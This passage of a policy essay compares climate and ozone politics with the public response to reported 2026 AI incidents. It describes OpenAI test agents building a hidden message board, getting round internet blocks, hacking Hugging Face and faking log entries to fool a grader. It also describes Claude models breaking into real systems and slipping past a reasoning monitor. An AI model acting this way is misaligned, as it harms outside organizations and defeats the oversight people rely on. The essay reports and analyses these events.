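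### A majority that thinks it is a minority

People can also agree without knowing it. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) asked 6,119 American adults in spring 2021 to guess what share of the country was worried about climate change and what share supported each of four policies. It compared their guesses with national polls from the same year, which described the policies in the same words. Here are three of the results.

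| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Supports a carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| Supports wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |

About 80% to 90% of people guessed too low on each question. Democrats and people in every state also guessed too low. People with doctorates were about as far off as people who had left school without a diploma. Viewers of conservative news guessed somewhat lower than others, though this is only a correlation. Sparkman and colleagues cite a study in which many congressional staffers, who help write laws, also underestimated support for limits on carbon pollution in their own districts.

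People outside the United States also underestimate how many others support climate action. Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024). They found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight global warming and 89% wanted their governments to do more. On average, people guessed that 43% of others in their country would give 1%. According to Our World in Data, people guessed too low in every country.

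The average guess here was below 50%. People tend to underestimate large shares on any subject, but guesses that were only pulled toward 50% would still average above it.

Most people want action but lack the common knowledge that would let them rely on one another's support. A politician who supports a carbon tax may keep quiet because she thinks her voters oppose it, and her silence gives the voters who do support it one more reason to think few others agree with them.

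Correcting the mistake seems to be harder than finding it. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) studied 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who believed that humans were causing climate change by 7.5 to 20.8 percentage points. Telling them the true figure had almost no effect on their willingness to change their lifestyles or their support for government action. It may have made them slightly more willing to speak up, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance. One possible reason for these weak effects is that each participant learned the figure alone, which does not create common knowledge.

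Support may also be weaker than this majority suggests, because people can tell an interviewer that they would give up 1% of their income without having to do it. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* describes an experiment in Germany and the United States in which participants said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones. This method hid their individual answers and revealed more doubt about human-caused climate change than direct questions did. Support also depends on how much a policy would cost people. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, found that 82% of people across dozens of countries very much supported protecting forests, but only 29% very much supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. A politician who doubts that her voters would accept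 a carbon tax may therefore be right, even when polls show broad support for climate action.

### Extreme weather as a warning shot

Fires, floods and heatwaves are climate change's closest equivalent to a warning shot. They are sudden and frightening, and they do less harm than scientists expect later. But they are hard to attribute to climate change, because extreme weather also happened before humans began warming the planet.

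Scientists estimate how much warming contributed to the risk of an extreme event by comparing two probabilities. If p₁ is the chance of the event in today's climate and p₀ is its chance in a climate that people had not warmed, the share of the risk that comes from warming is 1 − p₀/p₁. In June 2021, a heatwave killed hundreds of people in western Canada and the United States. Within about ten days, the group World Weather Attribution estimated that warming had made such a heatwave at least 150 times more likely, which puts the share above 99%. For a flood that warming had made 20% more likely, the share would be only 17%, so people could still attribute the flood to bad luck.

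Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020), in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, used differences in when fires reached Californian neighbourhoods to test whether fires changed how people voted on costly climate-related ballot measures. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, and the effect faded to almost nothing beyond 15 kilometres. It was concentrated in areas that voted Democratic and close to zero in strongly Republican ones.

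An effect of that size could decide a close vote in a burned district. But if one voter in twenty lived within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, the statewide result would move by less than a third of a percentage point.

The party difference suggests that mainly people who already believe in climate change see a fire as a warning about the climate. However, *Baptism by Wildfire* (2021), which matched survey answers from individual Californians to nearby fires and smoke, suggests that experience of fires may narrow the gap between the parties. But it dealt with policies for living with wildfires, and people can want protection from the next fire without accepting climate change. After an AI accident, people who disagreed about AI might similarly agree to protect water pumps better without changing how AI is developed.

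Evidence from other countries also suggests that interpretation matters more than exposure. Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries about five climate policies and asked how much they thought climate change had worsened extreme weather in their country. They also estimated the share of each country's population exposed to seven types of extreme weather over recent decades. People who saw a stronger link between the weather and climate change supported the policies more. For five of the seven types, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive than others. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but both differences disappeared after further adjustments.

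This does not prove that explaining the link would win support, since people who already favour climate policies may be more likely to blame climate change for a storm. The researchers also did not know which participants had experienced extreme weather. Among people who saw little link, support was higher in countries more exposed to droughts, floods and wildfires, which is hard to reconcile with the votes in California. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* reviews many earlier studies and describes their results as mixed.

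### From the ozone hole to a treaty

Governments responded much faster to the threat to the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the layer. The industry disputed the science, but many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978.

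In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. NASA's scientists soon confirmed and mapped the loss, and people began to call it a hole. On 16 September 1987, 28 months after the British paper, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to end nearly all use of these chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

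Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still debating whether CFCs or unusual weather had caused the ozone hole. Two weeks later, NASA announced the decisive measurements, taken by aircraft that had flown through the hole. In signal detection terms, governments could set a low criterion, acting on weaker evidence, because a false alarm would have done little harm.

| | Ozone layer | Climate change |
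|---|---|---|
| Source | A few families of chemicals | Mainly coal, oil and gas, which supply about 80% of the world's energy |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies, with DuPont making about a quarter of all CFCs | Thousands of companies, many of them state-owned |
| Substitutes | DuPont said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years | Expensive for electricity until the 2010s, and still scarce for steel, cement and flying |
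| Estimated cost to the United States | $21 billion for the Montreal Protocol | $325 billion for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 |
| Estimated benefit to the United States | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| News coverage | A hole that people could see on a map, and a link to skin cancer | Slow changes in averages, and distant harms |

In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the United States led on ozone and stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol largely because of the costs and benefits to Americans. The expected benefits of the Montreal Protocol to Americans were about 170 times the costs, while the expected costs of the Kyoto Protocol were about 27 times the benefits. The American government also expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them, so it had little need to worry about what other countries would do.

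### Whether cost explains the difference

The timing supports Sunstein's argument. Hansen testified less than a year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so Americans heard about both dangers from mostly the same newspapers and television networks, and in both cases industry spread doubt. If the quality of information had been decisive, the two responses should have been more alike.

American politicians also opposed an expensive climate treaty before their voters had divided over the science. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or set no limits for developing countries. At the time, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that warming had begun. Belief is also widespread today. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports averages across 63 countries of 85.7% for belief in climate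 change and 72.2% for support for climate policies. People who doubt the science will still use clean energy if it is profitable. Texas, which reliably votes Republican, generates more wind power than any other state.

But cost and information are hard to separate completely. The companies with the most to lose have the most reason to pay to spread doubt, so strong interests also produce bad information. Estimates of cost can also be wrong. Makers and users of CFCs warned that replacing them would be ruinous, but it was much cheaper than they had predicted. Sunstein's figure for the benefits of the Kyoto Protocol depends on how much weight economists give to harm in the distant future, and on the treaty's terms, which asked for only modest cuts from some countries.

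Cost seems to be the better explanation for why governments acted on ozone and not on climate change, but information helps explain some of what happened later, particularly in the United States. When Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022, solar panels had become cheap, and the law relied mostly on subsidies rather than taxes. No Republican voted for it, and in 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of it. By then the obstacle was partly political identity, although the law's cost to taxpayers and the oil industry's interests also mattered.

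### A small industry with little time

AI looks more like CFCs than oil in its number of producers, since a handful of companies train the most capable models and even fewer make the chips those companies need, but it looks more like oil in its commercial value. DuPont could sell its customers another chemical that did the same job as CFCs, whereas nobody has a safe substitute that does everything companies want from more capable AI.

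An AI company could also stress uncertainty in public, as Exxon did, while its own researchers were fairly sure of a danger. The public would be worse off than it was with Exxon, because academics could build their own climate models but cannot test an AI model that a company has not released. But several AI companies warn about their own products, which Exxon did not.

The lessons about expert agreement apply less well to AI. Climate scientists mostly agree about what is warming the planet, so a reporter can describe their view without giving equal space to its few critics. AI experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI will become, so a reporter who quoted only one side would make them seem more united than they are. Campaigners also cannot honestly cite a figure like the 97% of climate scientists who accept human-caused warming.

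The greatest difference between climate change and AI may be how much time people have to respond. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2015, 38 years after the earliest of Exxon's projections. The delay has done great harm, but every tonne of carbon dioxide that people avoid emitting still limits the damage. New evidence also arrives every year, so people who ignored one heatwave can learn from the next. AI developers now make large advances every few months, and if a later system escaped human control, people might not get a second chance to respond.

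Even a response as fast as the Montreal Protocol might be too slow for AI. Governments signed the protocol 28 months after evidence of the ozone hole was published, and AI companies could release several generations of models in that time. Governments had also been negotiating over ozone since 1982, and had signed a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before the evidence was published. Without that groundwork, the protocol would probably have taken longer.

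## How the AI incidents of 2026 were received

The first AI incident that many people called a warning shot came in July 2026, so governments have had less than five months to respond to it. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also got into other organizations' systems. Nobody died, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

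### Warning signs inside OpenAI

The trouble began when agents in training were given impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 12 May one agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in a software service that other agents also used: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the note and left their own, turning the service into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to get internet access, which OpenAI had tried to block. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the board and the internet access.

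On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, but decided the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling such incidents still did not understand how important the message board was.

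Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using flaws in its software and login details that its users had left exposed. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said that the company then added no safeguards. In a Chinese-language summary of the Times article, Yang (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every safety concern seriously and had since slowed some of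 its AI development.

The emails, as the Times describes them, were about monitoring in general, so they do not show that anyone foresaw a break-in. But the employees seem to have been right about the weakness. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products, which it had not been using in these tests, would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

OpenAI therefore had evidence of the problem for more than six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. It acknowledged in August that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. As in the British government in February 2020, the people who saw the signals either did not think they were serious or could not persuade those in charge. Deepfakes and political polarization had nothing to do with the delay.

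### How the public found out

The public first heard of the break-in on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had got into its computers. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company did not know whose model it was, but later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions with help from its own AI models.

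OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton said at the Black Hat security conference in August that staff had not realized their models had broken out again until Hugging Face's announcement (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, this time about its own network. Staff investigated and found stolen Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. On 20 July the two companies compared notes and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of these login details. OpenAI announced the incident publicly the next day.

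Attribution took four days, compared with more than six years so far for COVID-19. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had records and were willing to share them. OpenAI might have struggled to hide its part anyway, because the name of one of its servers appeared in Hugging Face's records. By then Hugging Face had also called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

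OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake in the tests, which an outside company had built, left the models connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it.

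Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations before it published its findings on 30 July. Neither had noticed the intrusion. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious. Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

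Without Hugging Face's announcement, these incidents might still be unknown. Hugging Face is a technology company with a capable security team, and it noticed the intruders within days, whereas the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Detection and disclosure, the first step from an incident to a response, therefore succeeded partly by luck. But one disclosure led to several more, much as one person's action prompted the next person's in Granovetter's crowd.

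### Belief in the reports

Few people seem to have doubted that the break-in happened. The culprit and the victim gave matching accounts, and neither stood to gain from denying it, so neither had reason to exploit the liar's dividend by dismissing real evidence as fake.

Critics were more suspicious of the companies' motives. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether Anthropic's report was a real worry or marketing. Constellation analyst Chirag Mehta summed up Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Someone who takes this view accepts the facts but may feel no more worried after hearing them, like the third group in the earlier Bayesian example.

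Marketing is a poor explanation for OpenAI's disclosure, since the FBI was already involved and the story made the company look careless. It is a little more plausible for Anthropic's, because nobody had accused Anthropic of anything and the company stressed in its July report that its newest model had behaved best. But Anthropic also volunteered that its models had attacked companies that were unaware of it, which was unlikely to win business customers.

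Within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, AI executives were demanding more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). In a statement that OpenAI published with its first account (OpenAI, 2026), Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thanked the company for its help but added that "any single company working in secret" would not solve AI safety.

OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. On 21 July the company called the more capable of the two models a "pre-release model". A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The company had also said that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, but outside investigators later concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

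Those investigators were two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into by the permitted method, which led many agents to look for a way to cheat.

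OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators marked places where it had removed material and said it had removed nothing else important. They had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had handled its own inquiry.

### Records that AI altered and AI read

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had altered some of the logs of their own actions, faking records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts studied. As far as the researchers could tell, these were small tests, and the agents meant to fool an automated grader rather than people. They looked for larger forgeries and found none, but warned that good ones would be hard to spot.

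The investigators also depended on AI to read the evidence. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. A version of the same model with fewer safeguards had taken part in the attack. The reading agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and they made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators saw no sign that the reading agents were lying to them, but could not rule it out. They also said they could not have done the work in the time available without them.

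While breaking into real systems, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested a new AI monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

These are the clearest signs from 2026 that AI can damage the means people use to establish what an AI did. The damage was small. Hugging Face's records, OpenAI's records and the agents' messages largely agreed, so a few faked commands could not change the overall account of what happened.

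### Civilizations or a shared folder

People argued much more about what the incident meant, and part of that argument was about language. At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel posted a plain-English account of the incident that spread very widely. In his telling, three secret AI "civilizations" arose at OpenAI in three months; the first two were each wiped out and came back, and the third ended up "taking over part of OpenAI itself".

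Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, collects the objections in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). The most detailed came from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness. Patel had written that the agents became giddy with excitement, desperately wanted things and died trying. Seth replied that agents are lines of code, which feel nothing and cannot die because they were never alive. He thought such language would distract people from OpenAI's poor containment, mislead them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights. Marcus agreed with Seth.

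Others found the story ridiculous. Jared Kubin, an investor, asked where the humans had been. He pointed out that the "civilizations" were programs writing text files to a shared drive, and that the agents had got into Hugging Face with passwords people had left in public.

Patel had some basis for describing the agents as excited. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board, and Wijk and colleagues also describe agents as excited. But language models learn to write from human text, so an exclamation is weak evidence of a feeling. Seth is convincing on this point, but less so when he says that agents cannot assume things or figure them out. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes they were supposed to capture. An engineer who wants to predict what such agents will do has good reason to describe them as having goals and beliefs,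 whether or not they feel anything.

Whether the software has feelings also makes no difference to Hugging Face, since software can break into a computer without them. But the language used to describe the incident may have affected who took it seriously. Kubin said that accounts like Patel's made him roll his eyes at the whole alarm, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expected people to react to an early and exaggerated warning.

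Some people who disliked the language still took the incidents seriously. Seth wanted much better testing and containment. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Marcus called for OpenAI to replace its management, and for the board to be liable if it did nothing.

### The charge of an industry-led panic

The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that reporters and politicians panicked because they uncritically accepted the AI industry's own claims about how powerful its products are. He cites Dalton, who called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, who said that the agents had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze" members. Higgins thinks such stories help companies control how the public and policymakers see AI.

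Some of Higgins's factual claims are inaccurate. He says that the agents coordinated because OpenAI had instructed them to, but Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had meant to isolate them. He may have been thinking of OpenAI's training of its research model to work with other agents, which one researcher suggested might explain the cooperation. He also denies that the agents were hacking or cheating, but they ran their own code on another company's servers, and many wrote that what they were doing was outside the rules.

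Lieu's "kamikaze" remark exaggerated behavior described in the investigators' report, making it sound more like war than it was. One agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and others had risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

Higgins's complaint about what outsiders could not examine is better founded. OpenAI chose the period that the investigators studied and agreed with them on the questions, which did not cover its safeguards. Anyone who blames the company's carelessness rather than its models needs information about those safeguards to support the claim.

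### Those who called it a warning shot

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" to the world, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Magazine*. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the incident was serious but thought OpenAI had missed the point by treating it as mostly an ordinary security problem. He also complained that the company's report quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning.

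People who used the same phrase could therefore want quite different responses. If agents escaped because their containment was weak, OpenAI should strengthen it. But stronger containment would only delay the problem if training had made the agents prone to do almost anything to pass a test.

Anthropic changed its view of its own incidents within weeks. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend. The models had apparently believed that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

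Anthropic had since rerun Mythos 5 from different points in the incident and changed the evidence in front of it. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but only unmistakable evidence did much to stop the model. Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. But Anthropic did not think this was a new kind of misbehaviour, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

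The correction gave more cause for concern than the first version, which the company had reasons to prefer. It came six weeks late. Someone who had read only the July report would have thought the problem was a badly configured test.

People also interpreted the incident through party politics. In a column that Welborn (2026) excerpted on the website Hot Air under the title *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria*, the conservative historian Victor Davis Hanson accepted that OpenAI's agents had "autonomously hacked another company's computers". But he objected that Democrats had seized on the alarm six weeks before the midterm elections to accuse Donald Trump of courting disaster, and that the left was demanding treaties of a kind that had often failed. He was objecting to how his opponents used the facts, which fits affective polarization better than belief polarization.

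### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans wanted AI to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls by Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC, and *The Economist* with YouGov.

| Poll and dates (2026) | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% | 10 |
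| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 55% stop or slow down | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down | not published | not published | |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
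| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% | 23 |

Much of the difference between 55% and 77% probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac asked about a slowdown that would last only until someone had checked that the AI was safe, which is easy to agree with. The CBS News question included no such condition, and 37% chose the current pace.

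The gap between the parties was 10 points in January and 22 to 27 points in the autumn. It may have grown as the election approached and Democrats criticized Trump's resistance to regulation. But Fox News asked about the use of AI while the later polls asked about its development, and AP-NORC counted independents with the party they lean towards. The Republican figure was 54% in both the Fox News and AP-NORC polls, so if the change is real, it may have come mostly from Democrats.

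Polls that repeat the same question suggest that most of the change in opinion about AI came before 2026. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for several years whether they feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 50% in 2025. In July 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72% of American voters wanted AI development to slow down.

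Quinnipiac asked in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, which *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) describes as little changed. The break-in did not affect most people's daily lives, so this question could miss a change in how dangerous they think AI might become. But the result does not support the idea that the summer's incidents transformed public opinion. None of these figures shows how many people had heard of the break-in or understood it.

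Republicans and Democrats differed less over the danger of AI than over the pace of its development. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports that 63% of Americans in a September *Politico* poll said there was at least a moderate risk of AI causing human extinction, with little difference between the parties. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If belief polarization were the main obstacle, the parties should disagree at least as much about the danger as about what to do.

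However, in a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own, as had just happened. Someone in the larger group could see the break-in as a lesson about hackers rather than about AI agents. And 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so warnings from those leaders might persuade as few people as their reassurances would.

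*Politico* also asked people to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, reports that 62% would stop and hope that other laboratories saw the same signs and stopped too (55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats). The other 38% would continue, even though they had nothing at stake in their answer, which suggests that a real company would find it hard to count on its rivals to stop.

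### What companies and governments did

The companies involved responded fastest. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all the work it had found that used the family of models behind the attack, and two days later it stopped training the main model. In September it suspended training of its most advanced models and dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site. Anthropic tightened its monitoring and set new rules for the outside companies that test its models.

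This supports Hubinger and Shah, who had expected a warning shot to change how companies behaved even if governments did nothing. But the companies could reverse these decisions, and most of the decisions made testing safer rather than slowing progress.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September and called on the whole industry to moderate its pace, but he did not propose that Anthropic do so alone. Anthropic says it supports a "coordinated, verifiable" approach, which a company would ask for if it were willing to slow down but feared its rivals would not.

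Trump refused to slow down AI development. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters, and "whoever wins AI, wins." He said that the country could put guardrails in place, but complained that "negative forces" were raising the subject. That complaint questions the motives of those giving the warning, but his argument about China does not depend on doubting the warning. A president who fully accepted that AI agents could escape might still refuse to slow down if he thought China would carry on. Similarly, Americans in 1957 believed that the Soviet satellite was real and responded by building more missiles.

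In October *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The government might find that hard to show in time, since OpenAI itself did not know what its agents were doing at the time.

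Politicians who favoured stricter rules also had to consider the AI industry's political spending. In August 2025, well before the break-in, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose what they saw as excessive regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. Wilkins quotes a complaint that the industry's side spends "huge amounts of money on defeating anybody who wants legislative regulation". In his view, neither party was willing to take advantage of the public's distrust of AI companies.

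The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A week later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

The lawsuit could have a real effect, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over records that the outside investigators never saw, and a large penalty would give other companies a reason to contain their models better. Guterres can only ask for a framework. His deadline for it falls about 16 months after the break-in, and governments would then still need to carry it out.

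### Which step failed

Of the six steps, acceptance and attribution went well. Nobody important seems to have claimed the break-in was fake, and OpenAI attributed it to its own models within four days of Hugging Face's announcement. Detection nearly failed because of how one company handled its alerts. The fourth step, agreeing on what the incident meant, partly succeeded because most people already thought AI was dangerous and moving too fast, but specialists disagreed on whether the problem was weak containment, badly trained models or careless managers.

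The polls partly achieved the fifth step. Several large polls in three weeks had the same result, and newspapers and broadcasters reported them. American politicians may have underestimated support for climate policies, but these results would have been hard for them to miss. Governments and companies, however, cannot learn from a poll whether their rivals would join a slowdown.

The largest shortfall was at the last step, when the president refused to slow AI development even though the public wanted a slower pace and the head of a leading AI company had asked for one. The refusal had more to do with China than with any doubt about the facts.

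This is consistent with the argument about collective epistemics, which holds that shared recognition is necessary for a society to respond, not that it is sufficient. But it makes the argument less important, because if rivalry and money can stop a warning at the last step, better information would not have helped. As with climate change in 1997, the obstacle appeared before the two parties disagreed much about the danger.

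Those who still blame poor collective epistemics could reply that the recognition was shallow. People tell pollsters they want a slowdown, but they said so in 2023 too, and politicians have little to fear from a preference that few people vote on. People also agree more easily that AI is moving too fast than on what to do about it. A voter who learned from Anthropic's July report that the problem was a badly configured test has no particular reason to demand a slowdown. On this view, the disputes over what the incidents meant did weaken the response, because they left its supporters without a common demand.

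This argument has some merit, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody has checked whether people who read different accounts of the incident wanted governments to do different things. Trump's reason for refusing would apply equally if the public had a single clear demand.

It is also too early to call the response a failure. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act eleven months after Sputnik, and it will not be eleven months since the break-in at Hugging Face until June 2027.

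The break-in was an easy test of whether people would believe a warning, because the victim was an AI company that could read its own logs, the developer admitted what had happened, and there were no bereaved families who might demand that someone be blamed. The organizations that Claude broke into better show what a harder case would look like. Two of them did not know anything had happened until Anthropic contacted them, and if Anthropic had chosen not to investigate, there would have been no report.

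## Ways to make a warning recognizable

California already required AI companies to report serious incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. A wider law would have helped only with the first of the six steps from an incident to a response. Researchers and campaigners have proposals for the other five, but nobody has tried most of them on AI.

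### Duties to report incidents

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), companies must report a catastrophe, or any loss of control over a model that results in injury or death. The law counts harm as catastrophic above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Companies must also report a model that dangerously deceives them, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a test and injured nobody, so the law may not have required a report.

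| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU, high-risk AI systems | August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |

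Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports the New York deadline. New York amended the act in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the final version closely follows California's law. Illinois has also passed an incident-reporting law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The stopped water pumps might not fall under any of these rules. Nobody in the town died, and a weekend without water costs less than $1 billion. European law covers disruption to vital services, but only if it is "serious and irreversible", and the water came back on Monday. A law that applies only to great harm will miss most warning shots, because a warning shot does limited harm by definition.

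In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This requirement would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the pumps. Monitoring matters as much as reporting because a company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed.

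Officials may also keep what they learn to themselves. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish only a yearly summary that names no companies. State legislators may see individual reports, but CalMatters (2025) notes that the reports may omit anything companies call a trade secret.

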